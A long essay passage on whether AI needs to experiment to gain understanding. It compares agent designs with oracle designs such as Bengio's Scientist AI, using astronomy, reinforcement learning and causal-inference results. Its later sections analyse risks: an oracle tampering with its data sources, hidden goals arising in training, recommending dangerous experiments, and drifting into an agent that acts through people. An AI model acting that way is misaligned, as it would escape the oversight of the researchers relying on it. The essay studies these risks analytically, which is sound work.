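Understanding something doesn't always require experiments on it. Astronomers can't move stars and geologists can't rerun the Cretaceous, but both fields have made a lot of progress.

Hacking argued in 1989 that because astronomers can't manipulate distant objects, they aren't entitled to be as confident that those objects exist as experimenters are that electrons do. His main example, as Anderl describes it, was that any mass bends light, so if space were full of small unseen masses, or microlenses, they could distort what telescopes record, and nobody could separate the distortion from the source. With better theory, astronomers later predicted that a microlens would make the object behind it brighten and fade over time, which telescopes can look for.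 This let them resolve an ambiguity that Hacking had thought permanent, without manipulating anything outside the solar system.

The philosopher Carol Cleland has defended geology and similar fields against the charge that they are inferior to experimental science, beginning with *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001). In a 2012 summary for SERC, an earth-science education centre, she writes that researchers in these fields first propose several explanations for a puzzling set of traces, then search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for better than its rivals.

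The extinction of the dinosaurs is the standard case. In 1980 a team reported unusually high levels of iridium, a metal rare in the earth's crust and more common in asteroids, in a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction. Quartz grains from the same layer had the kind of damage a violent impact causes. The last major piece of evidence was the Chicxulub crater, buried in Mexico. Geophysicists working for the state oil company had noticed it in survey data in 1978, and some of the decisive evidence, the rock samples that helped confirm it in 1991, had been in storage since the company drilled wells there years before.

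Cleland thinks historical scientists have an advantage, because an event usually leaves many more traces than anyone needs to identify it. A criminal may wipe away the fingerprints and still leave footprints, a receipt and a witness. Anderl doubts that this makes the past easier to infer, since many stories may fit the few traces that survive. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, objects that some important geological research doesn't look for a smoking gun, and that prediction matters more in these fields than Cleland allows. Neither criticism implies that geologists must experiment on the past to learn anything about it.

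People who believe that discovery needs experiments can fairly reply that these sciences depend on experiments done elsewhere. Chemists measured the iridium by bombarding the clay with neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Geologists recognised the damaged quartz partly because they had seen similar damage at nuclear test sites. Astronomers know how excited gases emit light largely from laboratory physics, and they use that knowledge to interpret spectral lines. For example, unusually broad lines from a gas cloud could come from a shock wave or from several overlapping clouds. If other lines show that the gas is also highly excited, a shock explains both facts, and astronomers can look for further lines that a shock should produce.

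Observers also keep collecting new data, and they choose which data to collect. Researchers apply for time on large telescopes, and panels of scientists decide where those telescopes will point. New instruments reveal objects that no earlier survey could have shown. Astronomers call the universe a "cosmic laboratory" because it contains so many objects in different conditions, but nature does not assign those conditions at random. Distant galaxies, for example, appear to us as they were long ago, when their surroundings were different too, so a comparison with nearby ones mixes the effects of age and environment. (Observation alone also has formal limits when the question is what causes what.)

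Astronomy and geology are therefore evidence against the idea that a learner must act on what it studies. They are weaker evidence that a fixed library is enough, since both fields have relied on a steady supply of observations that researchers chose to make.

### No new understanding, or slower progress?

The strong version of this view, that new understanding always requires new experiments, is false as a general rule. Special relativity is as clear a counterexample as general relativity. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz reconciled this result with the ether by proposing that objects shrink in the direction they move. In 1905 Einstein discarded the ether without needing a new experiment. Djajadikerta notes that both theories explained the known data about equally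 well, but that Einstein's proved far more fruitful, leading to the equivalence of mass and energy.

The view is right about some questions, which existing data can't settle however well anyone reasons, as with the three frames of the apple. Examples include how mercury behaves near absolute zero, as of 1907, and the choice between many theories in particle physics today. Nobody knows how much of biology also depends on new experiments. Kelly treats ageing as a clear case, while Amodei expects a good deal to come from combining facts that biologists have already published, though not from that alone.

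The weak version, that experiments limit how fast discovery can go, has much better support, at least in fields where tests are slow. Suppose a drug project needs twenty rounds of animal experiments, each lasting three months and depending on the one before. It will take five years even if the thinking between rounds takes no time. A better scientist might need only five rounds, but those would still take fifteen months. The time superhuman intelligence saves therefore depends on how many rounds it can avoid or run in parallel.

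Whether waiting for an experiment is a delay or a limit also depends on who needs the result. Researchers can wait three months for a result, and so can an oracle if people give it the result. An AI whose library is closed can't get even a result that arrives next month, so for that AI the wait is a limit.

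## The view that agents learn better than passive systems

Kelly and Amodei value experiments because they supply facts that the record lacks. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues more broadly that a system that can act will be better at learning and inference than a passive one, even on tasks that look like pure prediction.

Gwern argues that learning involves decisions about which examples a network should study, how long it should spend on a hard one, how many layers it needs and what data to collect next. In reinforcement learning, a system gets better at making decisions by trying actions, receiving a score called a reward, and shifting towards the actions that scored well. If it can learn to play a game this way, it can also learn to manage its own learning. A tool that leaves all these decisions to its designers doesn't get this benefit. Gwern concludes that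 the best tool can't be more intelligent than the best agent, and is "probably worse, and possibly much worse".

### Where a system can act

The essay sorts the useful actions by where they happen, and most of them happen inside the computer.

| Where the system acts | What it chooses | Contact with the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Within a computation | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, and how long to keep computing | None |
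| During training | Which examples to train on next, and how far to adjust after an error | None |
| In choosing data | Which examples to take from a dataset, or which new ones to request | None for existing examples; some for new ones, which someone must find or label |
| In designing itself | The number of layers and other settings of the network | None |
| In the environment | Which move to make or which experiment to run | Direct, unless the environment is a simulation |

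Attention is a familiar example from the first row. It lets a network give more weight to the parts of an input that matter most, such as the blurred corner of a photograph, and today's language models depend on it. Most people would not call this acting, since the network changes nothing outside itself. (Whether choosing what to think about is already a kind of goal-directed behaviour is a separate question.)

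An AI with access only to the complete library could therefore do most of what the table lists. It could reread difficult papers, skip duplicates and redesign its own network, but it couldn't obtain a measurement that nobody had made. Gwern's example of an unbalanced dataset shows the difference. A network trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will tend to answer "dog" every time. It can correct for this by giving the cat photograph more weight, but it needs more photographs to learn what other cats look like.

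### The argument that an agent is never worse

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can decline to do anything except answer questions, and then it behaves exactly like a tool. Let T be the set of all the ways a tool could behave, A the set of all the ways an agent could behave, and V(x) how well behaviour x performs. Since A includes everything in T,

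max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T

This is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. A real system has to learn good behaviour, and an agent has more possibilities to search than a tool does. Gwern therefore adds two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help. Where they do help, it must look far enough ahead for the gains from exploration to outweigh the losses.

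Suppose a tool answers 90% of questions correctly. An agent starts with the same accuracy but gives up 500 questions to test ten switches that might improve it, losing 450 correct answers. If none of the switches works, the agent has 450 correct answers after 1,000 questions and the tool has 900. The agent never makes up this loss, though after a million questions it is only 0.05% of the total. If one switch raises accuracy to 95%, the agent recovers the loss over the next 9,000 questions and is ahead from then on. But if 500 tests are too few to distinguish a useful switch from one that did well by chance, the agent may choose a switch that lowers its accuracy.

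Even when both conditions hold, the proof shows only that the agent is at least as good as the passive system. Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent. The proof also doesn't show which actions are worth having. The same reasoning proves that a system free to choose what to reread is at least as good as one that must read everything once, in order. Whether laboratory access adds much to that freedom depends on the subject.

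Gwern acknowledges that systems that make more of their own decisions are harder to build and can need much more computing power. They may need more or less data in total, because learning to make those decisions also takes data. Gwern expects their advantage to grow as tasks get harder, but that is a judgement about the evidence and doesn't follow from the proof.

### What a fixed dataset leaves out

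The better argument for a large advantage concerns coverage, or how much of what will be asked about is in the dataset. Records of expert behaviour leave out what experts know not to do. In the board game Go, for example, a ladder is a chase across the board that one side is bound to lose if the stones ahead are badly placed. Good players see this and don't play it out, so a network trained only on their games may respond badly when an opponent plays one out. A network that learns from its own games will play out losing ladders and learn how they end.

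Adding more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose a robot arm needs twenty correct movements in a row to pick up a cup, and has ten options for each. Random movements will succeed about once in 10^20 attempts, so even an enormous recording of them will probably contain no success. A robot that can repeat and improve its most promising attempts has a much better chance. (Choosing examples well can also greatly reduce the number a learner needs.)

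Gwern's main example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, and then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Self-play exposed it to positions that were not in the human games.

This is good evidence that trying things out can beat imitation. However, AlphaGo's environment was a simulation. The rules of Go are short and completely known, so a computer can work out the result of any move without anyone playing it on a real board. An AI with the complete library could practise Go in the same way, but it couldn't practise curing Alzheimer's disease, because nobody understands the disease well enough to write an accurate simulation.

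### The limits of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, apply the lesson of such programs to AI in general. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman in many important subjects. In their view, existing human data can't capture new theorems and scientific breakthroughs because these lie beyond what people currently understand. Instead, they say, systems should learn mostly from experience, meaning data the systems generate by interacting with an environment, because this data can keep improving as the systems do.

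One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more through trial and error, using software that checks whether each proof is valid.

Silver and Sutton also prefer rewards that measure results to rewards based on experts' judgment. If experts reward an AI for suggestions that look good to them, it can't learn to make a good suggestion that they underrate. For example, an expert reading a cake recipe can only predict whether the cake will taste good, while a person who eats the cake can report whether it did.

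They also argue from history that an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing hypotheses against the world. They write that an AI that never does this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

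These arguments are persuasive about imitation, but the library contains measurements as well as opinions. Einstein went beyond the physicists whose measurements he used, and a system rewarded for predicting measurements need not be limited to what the people who made them believed. AlphaProof doesn't show that a system needs contact with the outside world, since its environment was software.

The historical argument better supports the need for new observations than the need for a learner to act, because nobody in 1725 could have worked out Michelson and Morley's result by thought alone, but Einstein didn't run that experiment himself. Silver and Sutton themselves describe scientific agents that analyse observations, run simulations and suggest experiments, as well as ones that control a robotic arm.

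### Barak's reply

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gives action a much smaller part in producing intelligence. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he suggests thinking of language models as forklifts, which let a driver lift more than the strongest athlete but have no aims of their own. The models get most of their ability from pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed collection of text. Barak put pre-training at 99.9% of the computing power that went into such models, and described the later training that turned a predictor into a chatbot as a light "adapter".

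In a comment replying to Gwern's essay, Barak agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them, but disagreed about where their intelligence comes from. Barak argued that a model can take 3.6 trillion training steps when it predicts static data, but not when it has to act and wait for a reward at each step.

Pre-training provides much more feedback than reinforcement learning. During pre-training, the text supplies the correct token right after each prediction. During reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its final answer is graded right or wrong, and that grade carries at most one bit of information on average.

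Barak's figures describe 2023 models, and AI companies have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from later stages of training. Those stages are no longer well described as a "light adapter".

It is less clear how much new ability this training added. *How well does RL scale?* attributes most of the gains to models learning to make good use of longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that reinforcement learning also lets models do things they couldn't have done before, however long they reasoned. On either account, Gwern was right that models can gain from more than passive prediction. But much of this training uses problems whose answers a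 computer can check, so it is further evidence that practice helps and little evidence about whether laboratory experiments are needed.

Computing power is also a poor measure of what each kind of learning contributes. A surgeon may have spent far more hours reading than operating and still have learned a great deal from operating. Barak's argument shows that passive learning can be extremely productive, but not that it can supply everything.

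The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton agree with Gwern. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), they argue that every action is partly an experiment, because the agent expects a result and may not get it. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair learns that its map was wrong. They think such feedback helps explain why intelligence and agency evolved together in animals.

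A passive predictor, like an agent, gets feedback when its predictions are wrong, for example when it predicts the wrong next word. But an agent can also choose which predictions to test. A robot vacuum cleaner can go and check the one corner missing from its map, while a system that only watches has to wait until someone else goes there.

### What the theorems about agents prove

Two results from Google DeepMind seem to support this view, though they may not settle the matter. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. A causal model describes which things influence which others and how strongly, so an agent can use it to predict the effects of interventions.

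The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether a plant, picked at random from a large set of greenhouses, will flower. A gardener fertilises the plants in a fraction q of the greenhouses and cuts off all the buds in the rest. The agent knows q but cannot practise. If fertilised plants flower with probability p, the chance that the chosen plant flowers is q × p, so a perfect agent bets on flowering only when q × p is more than one half. An observer who sees the agent change its bet at q = 0.625 can work out that p is 0.8.

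The observer then repeats the test without fertiliser. If the agent now changes its bet at about q = 0.83, the observer can infer that unfertilised plants flower 60% of the time, so fertiliser raises the rate from 60% to 80%. Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all decision problems of this general kind, an observer who runs enough such tests can work out the whole network of causes behind the agent's score, including causes the agent never observes directly.

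If the agent is slightly imperfect, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causes. They also prove the converse, that someone with the correct causal model can work out the best decision after any such change, whatever the objective.

The sequel, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), deals with agents that pursue goals over many steps. It defines a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state. Richens and colleagues recover one of these probabilities by giving the agent a choice. For example, the agent might face a lever that sometimes releases a pellet. Before pulling it 100 times, the agent must commit to getting either at most k pellets or more than k. If a good agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, the lever releases a pellet about 30% of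 the time.

If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. A hundred pulls require a goal of 201 steps. For a goal of that length, if P is 0.3 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.05. Agents that can handle longer goals must have more accurate models. An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a world model, because it can know which of two levers is better without knowing how often either one works.

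Both theorems show that a competent agent must know certain things, but they don't show how it learned them. Similarly, a driver who can find the best route between any two points in London, whichever roads are closed, must know how the streets connect, but might have learned this by driving around or by studying a map.

The 2024 theorem holds however the agent was trained, and it covers only tasks in which the agent's decisions don't affect the environment. A system that labels medical scans counts as an agent under the theorem's definition, and an oracle could too. If an oracle gives good answers under a wide enough range of changes, it too must have a causal model. A later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect their environment.

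In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves related results for agents that do well on average and can't observe everything. Each prediction these agents make is a report that doesn't affect the environment. Nayebi also shows that full knowledge of what each action tends to do can leave some causal questions unanswered. For example, it may not reveal whether a particular plant that flowered with fertiliser would have flowered without it.

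Richens and colleagues ran the experiments for their 2025 paper in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from sequences of random actions, so their data came from interventions they did not choose. As the sequences grew from 500 to 10,000 steps, the average error in the world models recovered from the agents fell from about 0.16 to 0.03 for goals with a depth setting of 100.

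The theorems do create a difficulty for some passive systems. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if several models fit its training data and assumptions equally well. A system with only observational data will often be in that position. By their theorem, it then can't be reliable under all the changes they consider, however intelligent it is. The trials in the complete library reduce this problem, but only for interventions that somebody has carried out and recorded.

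Richens and colleagues note that where nobody can learn in advance how an environment works, an agent will need to do some learning on the spot, at the speed the environment allows. For example, a rescue robot in a collapsed building may have to push on a beam to find out whether it will hold, since no record covers that beam. But someone studying how damaged beams fail in general can use measurements from beams that other people have pushed.

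## The view that an oracle can leave the experiments to others

On the oracle view, discovery needs experiments, but the AI system that understands the results doesn't have to carry them out. The person who explains why beams fail need not be the one who tested them. Physicists already divide their work this way. Theorists work out which measurement would decide between two theories, and many of them never operate a detector.

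The main statement of this view is the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI. In it, Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that can predict the results of experiments can also work out which experiments are worth running, and that science therefore doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### The world model and the inference machine

One of Scientist AI's two parts is a world model, which produces causal theories to explain observations. It keeps multiple theories and weights each by its fit to the data and its simplicity, as in Solomonoff induction.

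Given a question and a possible answer, the inference machine returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over all the theories according to their weights. Suppose two theories of a drug fit the data equally well, and one implies a 2% risk of liver damage while the other implies 40%. If they have equal weights, the inference machine should return 21%. An ordinary network might have settled on either theory during training, and would then return 2% or 40% with no sign that another explanation fits just as well.

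Averaging exactly over every theory is impossible, so a neural network has to approximate the average. The world model can produce simulated data to train this network, which should reduce the need for real data. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading ones.

More computing power should bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities given the available data. It can't remove uncertainty that comes from missing data, which is why the proposal includes experiments.

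### One cycle of research

Suppose a new drug lowers blood pressure in rats, and the oracle has two theories that it rates as equally likely. According to the artery theory, the drug relaxes the walls of the arteries. According to the kidney theory, it makes the kidneys excrete more salt. Researchers could add the drug to a strip of artery in a dish and see whether the strip relaxes, or give it to a rat and see whether the salt in its urine rises. The oracle predicts the following:

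| Result | Probability under the artery theory | Probability under the kidney theory |
|---|---|---|
| The artery strip relaxes | 90% | 10% |
| Salt in the urine rises | 40% | 80% |

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the theories and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit. If one theory is 90% likely, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if one is certain, it is zero. The expected information gain of an experiment e is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

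EIG(e) = H(now) − Σₒ P(o | e) × H(after o)

Here o stands for each possible result, and P(o | e) is its probability, averaged over the theories.

The artery strip is equally likely to relax or not. Either result makes one theory 90% likely, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. In the urine test, the salt has a 60% chance of rising, which favours the kidney theory by two to one and leaves 0.92 bits. If it doesn't rise, the result favours the artery theory by three to one and leaves 0.81 bits. The weighted average is 0.88 bits, so the expected gain is only 0.12 bits.

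The oracle reports both figures, and people decide what to do. If the urine test costs a tenth as much, they might reasonably start there, since it would provide more information for the money. Suppose instead that they test the artery strip and it relaxes. They add the result to the data, the artery theory rises to 90%, and the cycle starts again. Repeating the test on a second strip now has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits, assuming that any errors in the two tests are independent. If the second strip failed to relax, the theories would be even again and the uncertainty would be greater than before the second test, although an experiment can't increase uncertainty on average.

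Real problems have too many theories and experiments to list in a table. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train a network on imaginary experiments to estimate the gain. A program picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory at random according to the current weights, and generates a result using that theory's probabilities. It then divides the result's probability under that theory by its average probability under all the theories, and takes the logarithm. If the program draws the artery theory and the strip relaxes, the value is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85. If the strip doesn't relax, the value is −2.32. Since the strip relaxes nine times out of ten under this theory, the average is 0.53, the same expected gain as before.

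Another network would then propose experiments, favouring those with a high estimated gain, and people would carry them out or simulate them. (*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) also combines a language model with this kind of experimental design.)

The calculation covers only the theories the oracle has thought of. Suppose the drug actually acts on the brain, so that the strip doesn't relax and the salt doesn't rise. If the two tests are independent under each theory, the oracle will rate the kidney theory, which is wrong, as 75% likely. The oracle gave this pair of results only a 12% chance beforehand, which is one warning sign. But somebody, or the world model, still has to come up with the brain theory.

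### What changed in 2026

Bengio now develops Scientist AI at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues specify more exactly how new results reach the system. Each training run uses a fixed dataset. People can add observations of a prediction's effects to the dataset for a later run, but they can't use them to reward or select the current predictor. Training therefore gives the predictor no reward for manipulating future data.

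The paper also separates facts from claims. A measurement goes into the dataset as a fact, while most text goes in as a record that somebody made a claim. In 1878, such a system could have treated the standard textbook's denial of the Hall effect as a claim that might be wrong.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set threshold even after a safety filter:

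P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. The conclusion depends on whether both numbers are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a predictor might have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Errors in a real network are unlikely to be independent, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody has yet established R for specific scenarios.

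LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) still presents the system as a way for researchers to generate hypotheses. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Bengio said he had focused too much on the predictor not being an agent. LawZero's next step is to build an agent from the predictor, using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Bengio's reason was that the world is demanding agents, which isn't evidence that an oracle would be worse at science. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, noted that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and expect it to arrive too late to matter.

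### Passive copies of active learners

If understanding depends on acting, a learner that receives the same data without acting should do worse. Researchers have tested this with animals, people and machines.

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs into a striped cylinder for a few hours each day. One kitten walked around while a mechanism copied its movements to a small gondola carrying the other, so both saw much the same thing. The active kittens learned to put out their paws when a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop, but the passive ones didn't. After two days of moving freely in the light, the passive kittens could do both.

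The passive kittens couldn't use sight to guide their own movements. An oracle doesn't need that ability to understand kidneys, so the experiment provides little evidence about scientific understanding.

Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis ran a more relevant experiment, published in 2014, in which people learned to sort shapes into two categories. Some participants chose which examples to see, while others saw the same examples in the same order without choosing. The choosers learned better when the rule depended on one feature, such as size, but choosing didn't help in the same way when the rule combined two features.

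Markant and Gureckis argue that people choose examples that test their own current hypothesis. Suppose Anna suspects that size matters and asks for two circles of nearly the same size. Ben, who suspects that the angle of a line matters, sees the same circles and learns little from them. This explanation fits the oracle view well, because an oracle that requests an experiment is in Anna's position even if somebody else carries it out. An oracle that only reads old papers is more often in Ben's. (How much data a learner can save by choosing well is a separate question.)

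In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney trained pairs of neural networks on 57 Atari video games. In each pair, the active network played the game and learned from the results. The passive network had the same design and learned from the same stream of data, but never controlled the game. It generally failed to learn to play well, even though the same data had been enough for the active network.

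These networks estimate how many points each possible action will eventually earn. If the active network overestimates an action, it tends to try that action, scores badly and corrects the estimate. The passive network may overestimate an action that the active network rarely takes, and the data may never correct the estimate. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some actions, and the errors grew during training. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) extends the comparison to agents that learn a model of their environment, and describes learning from one's own mistakes as a self-correction mechanism.

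This is a serious warning about learning only from other people's experiments. A system could read about thousands of trials and still make confident mistakes about a treatment nobody had tested. However, the passive network struggled because it couldn't get data about its own mistakes, and an oracle can request such data. If it overrates the artery theory, it can ask for the test on the artery strip and correct itself when the strip doesn't relax. The experiment also measured skill at playing games, where one bad move can lead to an unfamiliar position and then to more bad moves. A system that answers separate questions is less prone to this.

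### Learning to experiment by imitation

A system can learn how to experiment from someone else's data, even though the passive networks failed to learn a skill that way. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn from a textbook of past experiments how to run new ones successfully.

Their simplest test used five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed between rounds. In the training data, an expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effect on the others, and then used what it had learned to maximize a chosen variable. The learner was trained only to imitate the expert's actions.

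Lampinen and colleagues trained the learner only on cases in which D did not affect E, even indirectly. They then tested it on cases in which D strongly affected E. The learner set the variables, detected the new link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

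In a harder version, only five of the ten variables mattered in any round, and the learner received a list of those five. It learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the others alone, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

These learners had to intervene during the test. When Lampinen and colleagues only let them observe, they couldn't work out the new causes in the same way. But a learner doesn't need to set the variables itself. If it had asked a person to set D to 2 and the person had typed in the resulting values, it would have received the same information. The experiment therefore supports the oracle view, though it didn't test this arrangement directly.

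Explanations also helped. In another test, the rewarded object had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the data couldn't show which feature mattered. When the features no longer went together, learners trained to predict explanations that mentioned shape chose objects by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. Correct explanations in a library could similarly help a reader interpret ambiguous data.

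The causal systems in these tests were small and had no feedback loops, and the expert's demonstrations were almost perfect. Real scientists have to decide which variables exist before they can set any. Lampinen and colleagues also emphasise that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning in humans, animals and reinforcement-learning agents.

### What has followed for current models

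Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. They described a puzzle in which the model had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. It could change one feature of an object and then see whether picking it up was rewarded. After four worked examples that covered only two of the features, the model could solve puzzles about the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

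This test would be hard to repeat with today's leading models, because nearly all of them have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning. If such a model plans a good experiment, nobody can tell how much of the skill came from reading. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a key benefit of active training may be that models learn from data they generate themselves, which the passive Atari networks did not do. A model can get much of this practice inside a computer before anyone uses it as an oracle.

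Many developers are now combining the roles that the oracle view keeps apart. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe AI systems connected to automated laboratories, which form hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again. Rowstron and Chadha work at ARIA, a British research funding agency that has begun to experiment with AI in science. Such systems show that developers can automate the whole loop, but not that the loop needs a single agent, since the same model could send its designs to a technician. (How well AI-designed experiments work is a question for tests of those systems.)

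### Delays and fast experiments

One objection is that people would slow the oracle down. The delay is proportionally larger when experiments are short. If an animal study takes three months and people need two days to approve the request and return the results, they add about 2%. But if a chemical test takes ten minutes and each exchange with people takes a day, 200 tests in sequence will take more than six months instead of a day and a half. Requesting the tests in groups of 20 would reduce this to less than two weeks, but the tests within a group couldn't build on one another's results.

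A laboratory robot could remove most of the delay. It might run a fixed program, like the one that controlled the infusion pumps in the hospital example. Bengio and colleagues also allow for narrow agents, such as one that operates drug discovery equipment, with limits on what they can do and a Scientist AI checking their actions. But if the robot automatically runs whatever the oracle requests, the oracle's answers have direct effects in the world, and people give up some of the control they wanted an oracle to preserve.

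Some experiments also need decisions within a fraction of a second. In a fusion reactor, a computer may have to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second to hold the hot gas in place. An oracle could help design the controller in advance, but a person couldn't relay each reading to it in time. The Atari results suggest that a controller trained only on recordings of another controller might do badly until it could practise. This is a good argument for letting the controller act, but a much weaker one for giving control to the system that understands fusion, because the controller only needs to keep the gas stable.

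An oracle would also miss anything the experimenter didn't think to report, such as an odd smell or a colour change. Readers of published papers miss details in the same way.

### Whether choosing experiments is a way of pursuing goals

An oracle that ranks experiments by expected information gain uses almost the same standard as the knowledge-seeking agent that Genewein and colleagues describe, though it only reports the ranking. The ranking can still be dangerous, even if the oracle has no preference about how people use it, because information gain doesn't measure harm. For example, releasing a new virus in a city would reveal a lot about how it spreads. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that a Scientist AI estimate the harm from each proposed experiment and block those that are too risky.

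They also consider that an AI might tamper with its sources of information instead of learning about the world. To prevent this, they propose excluding such tampering from the experiments it can suggest and having it plan as if its own computations were outside the world it is studying. This seems easier for a test on an artery strip than for a study of how people respond to AI, where the system's influence is part of the subject.

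The oracle might also develop hidden goals during training. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, traces the goals of current systems to imitating text by people who had goals and to reinforcement learning. A program that applies the formula for information gain to an honest predictor's answers involves neither. This is a good reply for single experiments, but it's less convincing for long research programmes, where the best first step may be to build a new instrument that yields no information for ten years. To recommend that step, the oracle has to plan for what people will fund, build and permit. The more it optimises such plans, the more it resembles an agent that acts through people.

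The 2026 safety proof covers only a single predictor trained on a fixed dataset, and Bengio and colleagues treat the possibility that someone has engineered the data collection as a separate concern. In a repeated research cycle, each predictor's recommendations help determine the data its successor learns from. Training doesn't reward the predictor for this influence, so there is no obvious pressure to misuse it, but the proof doesn't show that a series of predictors would be safe.

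People could also turn an oracle into an agent without meaning to. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could happen if someone repeatedly asked the system how to achieve a goal, followed its answers and reported the results. A laboratory that ran every recommended experiment without review would come close to this, with knowledge as the goal. Reviewers can prevent this without understanding all of the oracle's reasoning. Even if they can't tell whether an experiment is the most informative one available, they can refuse to run it if they don't understand what it might do.

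## What passive observation cannot determine about causes

If reviewers refuse to allow an experiment, existing records may not be able to replace it. Even a perfect reasoner with unlimited records could not answer some questions about cause and effect. Researchers in causal inference have worked out fairly exactly when this happens, and which assumptions would make an answer possible.

### Two genes that usually match

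Suppose biologists check whether two genes, X and Y, are active in an enormous number of cells. Each gene is active in half the cells, and the two match in 90% of them. Both genes are therefore active in 45% of cells, neither is active in 45%, only X is active in 5%, and only Y is active in 5%.

Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023), in *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*, describe the old principle that if two variables X and Y are correlated, then X causes Y, Y causes X, or a third variable, called a confounder, causes both. This assumes that the biologists didn't create the correlation by the way they picked the cells.

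A structural causal model turns each explanation into something exact. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value from its causes and from chance, together with the probabilities of the chance events. Three such models fit the two genes:

- X causes Y. A fair coin sets X, and Y copies X with a 10% chance of error.
- Y causes X. A fair coin sets Y, and X copies Y with a 10% chance of error.
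- A hidden cause drives both. A fair coin sets H, perhaps a signalling molecule that nobody measured. X copies H exactly, and Y copies H with a 10% chance of error.

All three produce the same percentages, so a biologist who only looks at cells can't tell them apart.

Now suppose the biologists switch on gene X in every cell, an intervention written as do(X = 1). We predict the result from a model by replacing the equation for X with the constant 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. If X causes Y, Y still copies X and is active in 90% of cells. If Y causes X, the intervention overrides the equation that made X copy Y, but Y still depends on its own coin, so it is active in 50%. If H drives both, Y still copies H and is also active in 50%.

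| Model | P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | P(X = 1 given do(Y = 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden cause | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When X and Y are correlated, switching on X shows whether X causes Y. If X doesn't cause Y, biologists need another experiment, on Y, to find out whether Y causes X or a hidden factor causes both.

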